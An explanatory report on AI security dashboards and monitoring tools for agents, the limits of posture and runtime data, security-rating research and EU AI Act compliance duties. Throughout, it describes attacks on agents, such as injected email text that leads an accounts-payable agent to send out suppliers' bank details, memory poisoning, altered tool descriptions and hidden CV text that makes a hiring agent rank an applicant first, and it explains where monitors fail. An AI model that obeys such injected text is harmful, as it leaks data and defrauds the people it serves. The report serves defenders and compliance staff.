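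Connecting a platform does not bring in data about everything the agent uses. If the accounts-payable agent ran on Bedrock and its documents were in Amazon's storage, Microsoft could list the agent's owner and tools. Purview might not be able to identify the bank details in those documents, depending on what else the company had connected.

### Wiz and Cortex Cloud

Other AI-SPM products start from different data. Wiz scans a company's cloud accounts without installing software on each machine. It calls this "agentless", using "agent" in the older sense of a small monitoring program. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* describes a Cortex Cloud feature that combines a list of AI assets with the company's existing tools for finding and classifying sensitive data. The table summarises what the vendors say about their own products.

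| Product | Main data sources | Coverage | What raises a finding's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Dashboard for AI | Entra, Defender and Purview | Microsoft's AI products, MCP servers, and outside models, applications and agents such as Gemini and ChatGPT | Signals from the three products |
| Wiz AI-SPM | Cloud scans, plus monitoring of running systems | Major clouds, online business software and self-hosted systems | An attack path that connects the agent to identities and data |
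| Cortex Cloud AI-SPM | Cloud and software connections, plus data classification | Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, and connected online software | Sensitivity of the data, plus rules the customer writes |

Wiz says it lists the AI software and code libraries in a company's environment, so it might find an agent that a developer wrote and put on a rented server. It also checks whether the company has switched on cloud providers' protections, such as Amazon's filters for Bedrock. Like Defender's, its attack paths connect agents with accounts and data. When it finds a problem, it can open a ticket in the software that the company's engineers already use.

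Cortex Cloud's distinctive feature is its custom rules, which Palo Alto Networks says can identify misconfigurations specific to an organisation. A finance department might, for example, want a rule that no agent may both read bank details and write to outsiders. Palo Alto Networks gives no examples of custom rules, so it is unclear whether they can test for a combination of permissions. The company also says the product can block data theft in progress.

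Where the accounts-payable agent runs probably matters more than which features each product lists. If its mailbox and documents are in Microsoft 365, Microsoft can most directly see which files it opens. If a developer built it on Amazon's servers and its data is stored there, Wiz or Cortex Cloud may well produce a fuller record with less work. None of the three vendors' descriptions includes a measured detection rate. A company could run two of the products on the same systems for a month and compare the lists of agents they find.

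## What does a dashboard miss?

A dashboard could list an agent and still miss an attack on it. Posture data describes what an agent can do and runtime data describes what it did, but neither records why someone wanted it done. Some data never reaches the dashboard, and there may be too many alerts for anyone to check.

### What posture and runtime data can show

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 kinds of threat to AI applications and the records that could reveal each one. It recommends logging the source, age and a content hash of text that an agent retrieves, and checking the text for phrases that read like commands.

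The table below uses their lists to cover the main attacks on agents. "Intent" means evidence that somebody meant to cause harm. The entries are judgements, not measured detection rates, and assume that the company collects all the relevant data.

| Attack | Does posture data show the weakness beforehand? | Does runtime data show the attack? | Does either show intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Partly: it shows the agent's permissions and exposure to outside text, but not how the model will respond | Often, if the log holds the hostile text and the full tool call | Sometimes, if the text is blatant |
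| Changed tool description | Only if software compares it with the approved version | Yes, if the log holds descriptions and the contents of calls | Sometimes, but the new text may give a plausible reason |
| Malicious package or skill | Yes for known bad versions, rarely for new ones | Often only in network or mail records, not in the agent's log | Often, once somebody reads the code |
| Memory poisoning | Partly: it shows whether outside text can reach memory | Yes, if the log links the saved entry to its later use | Rarely, because a false fact looks like a true one |
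| Stolen credentials | Yes for embedded keys and missing authentication | Yes if the thief behaves unusually | Sometimes, from the pattern of use |
| Hostile message from another agent | Partly: it shows which agents can communicate | Only if the log holds the messages and their senders | Rarely |
| Runaway use of tools or computing | Yes if limits on steps or spending are missing | Usually, as a surge in calls or cost | Rarely, because a careless request can have the same effect |

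The intent behind a request matters least for runaway use, such as an agent stuck in an endless loop. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting an agent's steps, its tokens and the tool calls that each request sets off. A company could use those counts to spot a loop, and it would stop the agent whether an attacker or a badly worded request had started it. Before blocking an outgoing email, however, the company may have to decide whether the request behind it was honest.

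### When the agent does what it is allowed to do

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent on Monday to send forty suppliers' bank details to the company's new auditor. On Tuesday, a fraudster asks for the same details by email. Both times, the agent runs the same search and uses the same email tool with the same permissions, and a posture check gives the same result. The tool calls differ only in the recipient's address, and the agent has never emailed either address before.

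To tell the two requests apart, the company needs to know whose text led to the call. Zhang and colleagues propose classifying each tool result by whether it contains instructions where there should be only data. This would work well for a purchase-order lookup that normally returns a date and an amount. It is less useful for a mailbox, because honest suppliers' emails are full of requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate instruction can look just like a malicious one, so a detector strict enough to catch attacks also gets in users' way.

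A monitor can also flag unusual values. In an example from the same paper, a monitor blocks a payment request for far more than $1,000 because the payment tool normally handles smaller amounts. A fraudster's request for $900 would get through. Similarly, a monitor that might flag a request for forty suppliers' records would miss a single payment summary sent to one supplier's supposed new address.

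Fiddler AI's *AI Security Posture Management in the Age of Agents* points out that a tool call can be harmless alone and harmful in combination with another agent's output. Linking the calls in a task would therefore expose some attacks that separate checks miss, but not the false address, because the whole task looks like ordinary work. The only way to catch it is to ask the supplier, for example by phoning a number the company already had on file. Requiring a clerk to confirm every new address this way would protect the company better than another alert.

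### Missing, late and incomplete data

Microsoft's dashboard tells customers which of its source products they have not deployed, but gaps within a product are harder to notice.

Missing licences are one cause of gaps in a dashboard. According to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), all Microsoft cloud customers get a basic inventory of agents, but posture findings and threat detection require an Agent 365 licence. An unlicensed company could therefore see an agent listed with no findings and wrongly assume it has no problems. Coverage may also vary between agents within one company, because an agent's activity does not qualify for Agent 365's protections if the agent belongs to an unlicensed user.

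Settings can have the same effect. In July 2026, Microsoft put Defender's security features for AI agents under a single switch, and turning it off disables them all. Customers also had to rewrite any saved searches and custom alerts that used the old inventory table. A team that didn't do so could have kept relying on an alert that no longer covered its agents.

A dashboard also lacks data on agents that nobody has discovered and platforms that nobody has connected to it. Even on its own platform, Microsoft supports Purview's data security policies for Azure AI services only when a call identifies the user behind it. The accounts-payable agent answers email under a service account with no user present, so these policies might not cover it unless its developer supplied a user's identity with each call.

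A company's dashboard also doesn't cover other organisations' systems. Fiddler notes that there is no standard way to check an outside agent's security posture before one's own agent deals with it. If the finance department connected its agent to another company's service for checking bank details, the department could monitor what the agent sent but not what the service did with that information.

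When data arrives late, an empty dashboard can also be mistaken for good news. One customer commented on Lowe's announcement that the dashboard's risk area was empty after 48 hours, and reported the same problem after two weeks. Two comments by one person do not show how common the problem is, and the cause may have been the customer's own set-up. Still, a dashboard should clearly distinguish "no risks found" from "no data received".

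Logs may arrive on time and still leave out what an investigator needs. According to Microsoft, agents send Defender whatever their developers have set them up to record, which might not include inputs and outputs. If the developer of the accounts-payable agent had recorded only the names of tools, the log would show that the agent sent an email but not who received it. Baek and colleagues found incomplete records of what agents did even in the research they reviewed, which was partly meant to record agents' behaviour.

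Defender keeps session data for up to 30 days and inventory data for up to 180 days. If the agent saves a fraudster's false address in its memory and first uses it five weeks later, Defender will already have deleted the record of the session in which the agent read the fraudster's email, unless the company kept its own copy. Incidents can go unnoticed or unreported for longer than five weeks. The Australian authorities learned of the Medicare intrusion three months after OpenAI detected it.

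Logging and monitoring can also fail, by accident or through interference, and the dashboard then shows less than is really happening.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even with complete data, a detector has to find a few hostile actions among many harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents perform one million actions a day, ten of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the detector raises 9.5 real alerts and about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 1,000 is real.

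In general,

share of alerts that are real = *d* × *h* / (*d* × *h* + *f* × (*N* − *h*))

where *N* is the number of actions, *h* the number of hostile ones, *d* the share of hostile actions the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. Because *N* is so much larger than *h*, the result depends mostly on *f*. A perfect detection rate would add only one real alert every two days, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,900 false alarms a day.

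| Detector | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check them all, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of harmless actions | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,670 hours |
| Flags 0.01% of harmless actions | 100 | 9.5 | 1 in 12 | 18 hours |
| Flags 1%, but checks only 5,000 risky actions | 50 | 9.5 | 1 in 6 | 10 hours |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would need more than 200 people to check every alert. If it could check only 100 alerts a day and chose them at random, it would find a real one about once every ten days. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, three people could check every alert.

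The 1% is not especially pessimistic, since PromptArmor, the best detector in the memory-poisoning tests, had the same false-alarm rate.

In the last row of the table, the original detector checks only risky actions, such as emails to new outside addresses from agents that can read confidential records. Posture data can help a company choose which actions to check, since it shows which agents have dangerous combinations of permissions. The example assumes that all ten hostile actions are among the 5,000 checked. The detector would miss any hostile action outside that group, such as a theft through an address the agent had used before.

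Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar approach, mainly to avoid slowing applications down. Simple fixed rules would check everything, and a language model would examine only the risky or ambiguous cases. If that second check dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and kept 95% of the real alerts, the company would have about 100 false alarms and nine real alerts a day. The results would be worse if the language model tended to make the same mistakes as the rules.

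### Do better scores mean fewer breaches?

Much of the research on this question concerns commercial security ratings. Companies such as Bitsight score an organisation using publicly visible evidence, such as services it has exposed to the internet. According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), other companies use these scores when choosing suppliers or arranging cyber insurance.

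*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) studied 257 US hospitals that had reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 and 331 similar hospitals that had not. It used Bitsight's ratings, which run from 250 to 900. Because a known breach can lower a hospital's rating, the study used ratings from before each breach. It also controlled for lasting differences between hospitals, such as size and ownership.

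Each extra point on the rating was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach. Over 50 points, that compounds to about 26% lower odds (0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.74). The study could not rule out that other changes within a hospital, such as new technology, affected both its rating and its risk of a breach.

The paper's estimates of breach probability are much less reliable. The abstract gives a yearly probability of 14% to 33% for hospitals with low ratings, but the results section gives 38% to 49%. At a rating of 400, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 74%. Breached hospitals made up 44% of the sample but only about 5% of the roughly 4,800 hospitals it came from, so the probabilities would be too high for an ordinary hospital in any case.

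A larger study supports the link between ratings and incidents. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan combined Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents, according to Dark Reading's *Study Finds Significant Correlation Between BitSight Analytics and Cybersecurity Incidents*. According to Bitsight, the overall rating and 13 of its components correlated with attacks that Marsh McLennan's clients reported to insurers from 2018 to 2021. Marsh McLennan chose the method independently, but the two companies are business partners, as Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity* reported.

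Bitsight (2022) concludes that poor performance in these areas "increases the risk" of an incident, but a correlation cannot establish that. A capable IT department may give a company both a good rating and few breaches, even if the rating's components do not affect the number of breaches. *STRisk* (2024) cites research in which more investment in IT security was associated with a higher risk of a data breach. Security spending presumably does not cause breaches. Companies that attract attackers probably spend more, and companies that spend more may notice breaches that others miss.

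A measure can also predict breaches without being a useful target. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) presents a model that predicts breach risk from the technologies visible on organisations' websites, partly because internet scan data is missing for many small and medium-sized organisations. The paper describes the model as highly accurate, but a company that changed its website to resemble a safer company's would not necessarily become safer.

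These results are only indirect evidence about AI dashboards. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) notes that outside ratings miss many aspects of a company's internal security. An internet scan would not reveal that the accounts-payable agent can read every supplier's bank details, but posture tools are designed to find such problems. AI posture scores might therefore predict incidents better than outside ratings do, but somebody would have to test that.

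Evidence about AI is scarcer. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large, long-term studies had compared incident rates under different kinds of AI security framework. Koyejo was discussing detailed technical standards and broader governance rather than posture scores, but the evidence on AI posture scores is unlikely to be better. Microsoft's shared risk rating for agents entered preview only in November 2026, so there has been little time to compare it with later incidents.

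### Scores that reward the vendor's own products

Microsoft Secure Score, which covers Microsoft 365, measures how many recommended security controls a customer has adopted. Microsoft warns that the score does not measure how likely a breach is. It also isn't much use for spotting an attack in progress. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *M365 DEF-SSCO-E3*, which matches the product to known attack techniques, rates it as minimally useful for detecting one of them, the misuse of remote login services.

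For each product a customer has, Microsoft's Secure Score lists recommendations that include features needing a more expensive licence, and the score isn't adjusted for customers who lack that licence. This is defensible, because a missing control is a gap whether or not the customer has paid for it, but it makes buying an upgrade one way to raise the score. Microsoft says customers also get points if they address a recommendation with another company's software.

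The Security Dashboard for AI assesses adoption of Microsoft's own AI security features. It would be more useful to companies that use products from several vendors if it also credited equivalent non-Microsoft controls, as Secure Score does.

Customers can also distort a score once buyers or insurers pay attention to it. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* presents a model that estimates how much a planned repair would raise a company's rating, without revealing the rating firm's exact scores. The model helps companies plan, but it also makes it easier to choose repairs for the points they add. A more important repair, such as withdrawing the accounts-payable agent's access to bank details, may add fewer points.

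Fiddler, a Microsoft competitor, warns that some vendors have put an AI label on ordinary cloud scanning, and that a daily check of settings cannot detect an agent that starts behaving dangerously between checks. Fiddler sells the continuous monitoring it recommends instead, but its point about daily checks is sound because the accounts-payable agent's behaviour can change with the next email.

### Monitoring the whole system, or joining up the tools

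Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat attacks and failures in AI applications as normal operating conditions. They base their approach on endpoint detection and response, in which software monitors a company's computers for signs of intrusion and staff investigate what it finds. They divide a request's path through an application into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer, and want companies to keep linked records of all eight. If an application leaked bank details in an email, an investigator could then trace the leak back through the document search to a fraudster's message.

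They find three alternatives useful but insufficient. Red-teaming happens at intervals and covers only the attacks that testers think of. Filters and other guardrails examine single inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, so they can miss an attack spread over several stages. Better training makes a model fail less often but does not eliminate failures.

System-level monitoring has its own drawbacks. Checking text with a second model takes time. Detailed logs create another copy of sensitive data, so Zhang and colleagues recommend removing secrets from the logs and tracking who opens them. When another company runs the model, its customers and outside researchers may be unable to get the records they need. Zhang and colleagues call on cloud providers to make some of these records available.

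The proposal would also increase false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day, and the company monitors 20 signals that each wrongly flag 0.1% of them. If the signals' mistakes were unrelated, about 2% of the actions, or 20,000 a day, would set off at least one alarm. Zhang and colleagues would rank alerts by severity, but they support their proposal with argument and constructed examples, not measured detection or false-alarm rates.

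Vendors instead emphasise that security teams have too many separate tools. Lowe argues that bringing findings together makes oversight easier, saves time and reduces the risk of human error. The argument fits the case of the accounts-payable agent, whose records look harmless when viewed separately.

Lowe's evidence consists of opinions. In a Microsoft survey, 86% of leaders preferred integrated platforms to separate tools. In a 2024 survey by AuditBoard, which sells risk-management software, 53% of security professionals said their management of AI risk needed improvement, but that does not show that a dashboard would help. In November 2026, Microsoft also quoted a security officer in the government of Nunavut, Canada, who welcomed a "single pane of glass", but the officer was praising Microsoft's software for security operations, not the AI dashboard. None of this shows that teams with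 a joined view catch more attacks or catch them sooner. A company could test that by staging harmless attacks and timing two teams, one with the joined view and one with separate tools.

System-level monitoring and dashboards are compatible. Monitoring links the steps of one task, so it could show that a stranger's email led the accounts-payable agent to send out bank details. A dashboard links findings about many agents, so it could show which others have the same dangerous permissions.

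## How far can a dashboard support regulatory compliance?

The records behind a dashboard can help a company show a regulator or a customer that it controls its AI. They are good evidence of which agents the company runs and what those agents can access, but much weaker evidence of whether an agent treats people fairly or whether anyone supervises it properly.

### Laws, standards, guidance and audits

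The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on AI. A company that breaks its rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

A voluntary standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, binds only organisations that adopt it or promise in a contract to follow it. Official guidance is a public body's advice or its interpretation of a law. Companies may ignore it, though after an incident they might have to explain why they did. An auditor compares evidence with a set of requirements and reports whether the organisation meets them. The requirements can come from a law, a standard or the company's own policy, so passing an audit means little unless the reader knows which requirements were checked.

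In the EU, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the parts of the law the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission calls standards voluntary but decisive for legal certainty. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act, missed their August 2025 deadline, and this delay was one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

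### How software turns a clause into a check

Compliance software breaks a law or standard into requirements and connects each one to something a company can check. Microsoft's product, Purview Compliance Manager, has four templates for AI, which cover the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 (guidance on AI risk) and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. According to Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365, all four are premium templates. The baseline assessment that most customers already have does not specifically cover the AI Act, though some of its controls overlap with the Act's.

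One clause of the Act requires companies that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months. A template could turn this requirement into a check as follows.

1. A compliance specialist restates the clause as a control: keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months.
2. The specialist links the control to a setting. The check might be whether a retention policy of at least 184 days, the longest that six months can be, covers each system's logs.
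3. The software reads the setting and records a pass or a fail with the date.
4. It combines this result with others into a score for the whole law.

The clause requires a log retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, but the control includes only the minimum. The check covers only systems that somebody has labelled as high-risk, and it would pass a system that has a retention policy but writes no logs. A lawyer still has to decide whether a pass satisfies the clause. Many controls have no setting that a dashboard can read, so a person has to upload a document, such as a training record, and mark the control as complete.

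One check can count towards several templates, since most frameworks require logs in some form. This saves work, but a mistake in the check affects every assessment that uses it.

Microsoft (2025) also announced a feature that uses AI to convert a PDF of any regulation into controls, with general availability planned for August 2026. It could help a company subject to a local rule that has no template. Someone should check the controls against the PDF, and confirm that the PDF is still current. Controls generated from a 2024 PDF of the AI Act would have the wrong dates, because the EU changed them in July 2026.

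Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI has far less on compliance. Microsoft lists "compliance insights" among its reports for executives, and a user who selects an AI asset can view its compliance status. Microsoft doesn't name the laws or standards behind that status, or mention Compliance Manager in its description of the dashboard. A CISO could export the dashboard's inventory to show which agents exist, but would need Purview for an assessment against each clause.

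For agents built on Foundry, Microsoft's *Establish AI Compliance Documentation* recommends combining a Compliance Manager assessment with a report from Foundry. The report includes the model's version, content filter settings and evaluation results. An auditor could use it to check claims entered by hand in the assessment.

### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The AI Act regulates most systems according to their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a medical device. The accounts-payable agent fits neither category, so it is probably not high-risk under the Act, although a fraudster could steal forty suppliers' bank details through it.

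Suppose the same company's personnel department uses an agent to read job applications and rank the candidates. This agent would be high-risk even if its permissions were perfect.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The table gives the main dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

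| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes without consent; deadline for older systems to mark synthetic content |
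| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The duties on logging, cybersecurity and the use of high-risk systems apply only from the last two dates. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which publishes the Act's text, gives the same dates for the duties of companies that use such systems.

The start date for incident reporting is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, because the article is in a chapter that the EU did not postpone. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission does not include incident reporting among the rules it began to enforce in August. Most likely, nobody has to file these reports yet, though a company that already runs a hiring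 agent should ask its lawyers.

Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside them for years. It is unclear whether a new model or an extra tool would count as a significant change. A company relying on this exception would need dated records of the agent's components, which a good inventory provides. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

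Two duties already apply to the accounts-payable agent. Under the transparency rules, its provider must design it so that suppliers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The company must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use the agent. The July amendments clarify that the company does not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Who has to do what

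The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.

A company that buys a hiring agent is a deployer under the Act. If someone in personnel builds one in Copilot Studio and the department starts using it, the company is probably also a provider, which must meet the Act's requirements for how the system is built. This is a good legal reason to search for unofficial agents, since the people who build them may not know they have created these obligations.

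A provider also needs written agreements with the companies that supply its model, tools or other components, setting out what information and technical access they will give. A bill of materials shows which companies these are.

#### Logging

The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the Act also lists the minimum information to log, including the start and end of each use. It has no such list for hiring agents, and aai-institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

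A provider would have a weak argument that a list of tool names and times is enough, because such a log could show that the agent ranked a candidate but not which text it had read beforehand.

#### Cybersecurity

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but a CV with hidden text that makes a hiring agent rank the applicant first would count as an input designed to cause mistakes.

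The Act sets no maximum attack success rate and requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. A posture tool can show that the provider has switched on a filter and restricted the agent's tools, but not that these measures are enough to meet that requirement.

*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns Article 15 of the EU AI Act into yes-or-no checks. One check is whether somebody has completed and recorded tests of the system under difficult conditions. The answer would be yes even if the system had failed the tests. The checklist also applies Article 15 to both providers and deployers, whereas the Act makes the provider responsible for meeting it. A deployer that followed the checklist literally could pay for tests that the provider should have done.

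A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products. The July amendments added a matching paragraph to the AI Act.

For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, providers assess their own systems. Approved outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. The new list of technologies that these bodies can seek approval to assess includes "Agentic AI", one of the Act's few mentions of agents.

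#### Use

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the hiring agent, and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. If the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses the agent. If it used a similar agent to assess its own staff, it would have to tell them and their representatives beforehand.

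### Keeping the logs for six months

The duty to keep logs takes some work to apply to a real agent, even though it looks like the easiest one to automate. If the hiring agent goes into use in January 2028, the company must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the agent's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

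Microsoft's products hold several records about such an agent, and most of them are not the log that the Act refers to.

| Record | What it contains | Is it the agent's own log? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's event log | Whatever the developer chose to record, such as applications read and rankings produced | Yes | Set by the company or the vendor that hosts the agent |
| Defender session data | Activity that the agent reports to Defender | Partly; it may copy some of the same events | Up to 30 days |
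| Defender inventory | The agent's model, tools and permissions, with earlier versions | No; it describes the agent and not its decisions | Up to 180 days |
| Purview record of prompts and responses | Text exchanged with the agent | Partly; it may leave out tool calls | Set by the customer |
| Purview audit log | Who used an AI application, when, and which files it opened | Partly; it covers use of the application | Depends on the customer's licence and settings |

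Defender's 30-day retention period therefore does not by itself break the Act, because the company can keep the agent's own log elsewhere. It becomes a problem if Defender holds the only copy. For example, if the agent ranks an applicant last on 10 January 2028 and the applicant asks why in June, the company should still have the log, which it should keep until at least 10 July. Defender would have deleted the session by 9 February.

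The inventory data could disappear on 8 July, two days before the six months are over. The Act may not require the company to keep this data, but without it the company might be unable to show which model and instructions the agent used to rank the applicant.

To meet the duty, the company could take these steps.

1. Ask the provider which events the agent records and where. If they are on the provider's servers, the contract should give the company access to them.
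2. Decide how long to keep them. Six months may be too short if rejected applicants have longer than that to bring a discrimination claim.
3. Check the period with whoever is responsible for data protection, because the log contains personal information about people the company never hired.
4. Set up storage that keeps the log for the chosen period and then deletes it.
5. Try to reconstruct a decision that is five months old.

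Compliance software can check the setting in step 4 every day. It can store the reasoning behind steps 2 and 3 but cannot judge it. Step 5 is the best test of the whole arrangement because it would also reveal a log that leaves out important information.

Purview could do part of step 4. Microsoft lets customers set retention policies for prompts and responses in Copilot Studio, and in other AI applications if they have chosen to capture the content. Covering agents on another company's cloud takes extra development work. Purview's audit log records what happens when a user interacts with an AI application, so it may contain little about a hiring agent that processes job applications overnight with no user involved.

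### Reporting a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For a hiring agent, the most likely of these is a breach of rights laws through discrimination. For example, an update might cause the agent to put every applicant over 50 at the bottom of the list.

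Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The provider must report to the authorities within 15 days of either the provider or the deployer becoming aware of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission published a template for these reports with the draft guidance.

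A provider that made both the model and the system usually reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as finance, providers report under the AI Act only when an incident infringes fundamental rights, as the discrimination case would.

Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Security teams normally want to repair a fault at once, but deleting a poisoned memory or replacing the agent's instructions may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, so they should save a copy first. Deployers must, however, suspend the agent when they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

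A dashboard helps with the deadlines because it records when an alert appeared and when someone responded. Those times could also prove that the company reported too late. But Microsoft's dashboard checks for leaks, weak settings and unusual logins, and none of its five risk categories covers unfair rankings. The company would be more likely to learn of the discrimination from an applicant or a recruiter.

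If a fraudster stole bank details through the accounts-payable agent, Article 73 would not apply, because the agent is not high-risk. The company might still have to report the theft under data protection law or the rules of its sector.

### ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the Five Eyes guidance

Organisations that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct the problems they find. An outside auditor can then certify them. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI within a scope it chooses, so a company could be certified for its customer service even if no one had reviewed the agents in its finance department. The certificate also does not create a presumption that the company complies with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

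NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify that anyone follows it. Companies can use it to find gaps in their own practices, but outsiders cannot easily check a company's claim to follow it.

More specific American guidance for agents is still in preparation. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems with several agents. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term, and NIST renamed the project on 20 October.

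NIST has published an outline for only one of its overlays, the one for predictive AI. It released the outline in January 2026 for discussion at its second workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, a separate project to apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Any claim that a product complies with NIST's overlays for agents is therefore premature.

US federal agencies already have to apply the catalogue's controls to their information systems, and the controls cover agents running on those systems as they do any other software. Private companies can choose whether to use the catalogue unless a contract requires it.

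In May 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warns that agents can gain privileges they should not have, behave in unexpected ways and leave it unclear who is accountable. The agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend layered defences, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and regular assessments.

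None of this guidance binds a private company, but it is probably more useful to the finance department than the AI Act. It applies to all kinds of agents, and if the department followed its advice on access, it would withdraw the accounts-payable agent's permission to read bank details.

### What a dashboard can prove

The table sorts common duties by how much evidence a dashboard can supply, assuming that it receives complete data.

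| Duty | Evidence from a dashboard | What people have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Know which AI systems the company runs | Strong: a dated inventory | A search for AI that the tools cannot detect |
| Limit access | Strong: permissions and logins | The reason an agent needs each permission |
| Keep logs | Strong, if it checks the right log | A decision on the period, and a test of whether the log is usable |
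| Protect the system from attack | Partial: settings, findings and alerts | Attack tests, and a judgement on how much protection is enough |
| Detect and report incidents | Partial: the times of alerts and responses | Recognition of harm that sets off no alert |
| Use the system for its intended purpose | Little: the purpose somebody entered | A comparison with how staff really use it |
| Oversee it competently | Little: names and approval times | Evidence of the supervisors' skill and authority |
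| Assess its effects on people | Very little: which personal data it uses | A study of the results, and conversations with those affected |

Records can sometimes disprove a claim about oversight or purpose, but they can never confirm one. Suppose a recruiter is supposed to review every ranking, and the log shows 400 approvals in 30 minutes. That is 4.5 seconds each, which is too short to review an application. If the log showed ten minutes each, the recruiter might have read every application carefully or been away from the desk.

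An inventory may list an agent as only scheduling interviews. If its activity log includes scores it produced for candidates, the listed purpose is wrong and the agent may be high-risk. The company needs somebody to compare the two records, because the software detects no error in either one.

Software can also help with the paperwork for assessing effects on people. Microsoft's Priva Privacy Assessments document how a company's applications use personal data, and the July amendments require the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire, with an automated tool, for the Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights. A person still has to decide questions such as whether it is fair to reject someone because of a two-year gap in their employment.

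### Does automated evidence encourage box-ticking?

A critic of automated evidence would say that companies will do what the software measures and neglect the rest. Suppose a template has 40 requirements, of which software can check 30. A company that passes all 30 and ignores the others scores 75%, which looks respectable to its board. But the ten it ignored could include human oversight, fairness and the purpose of each agent, the parts of the law that protect applicants most.

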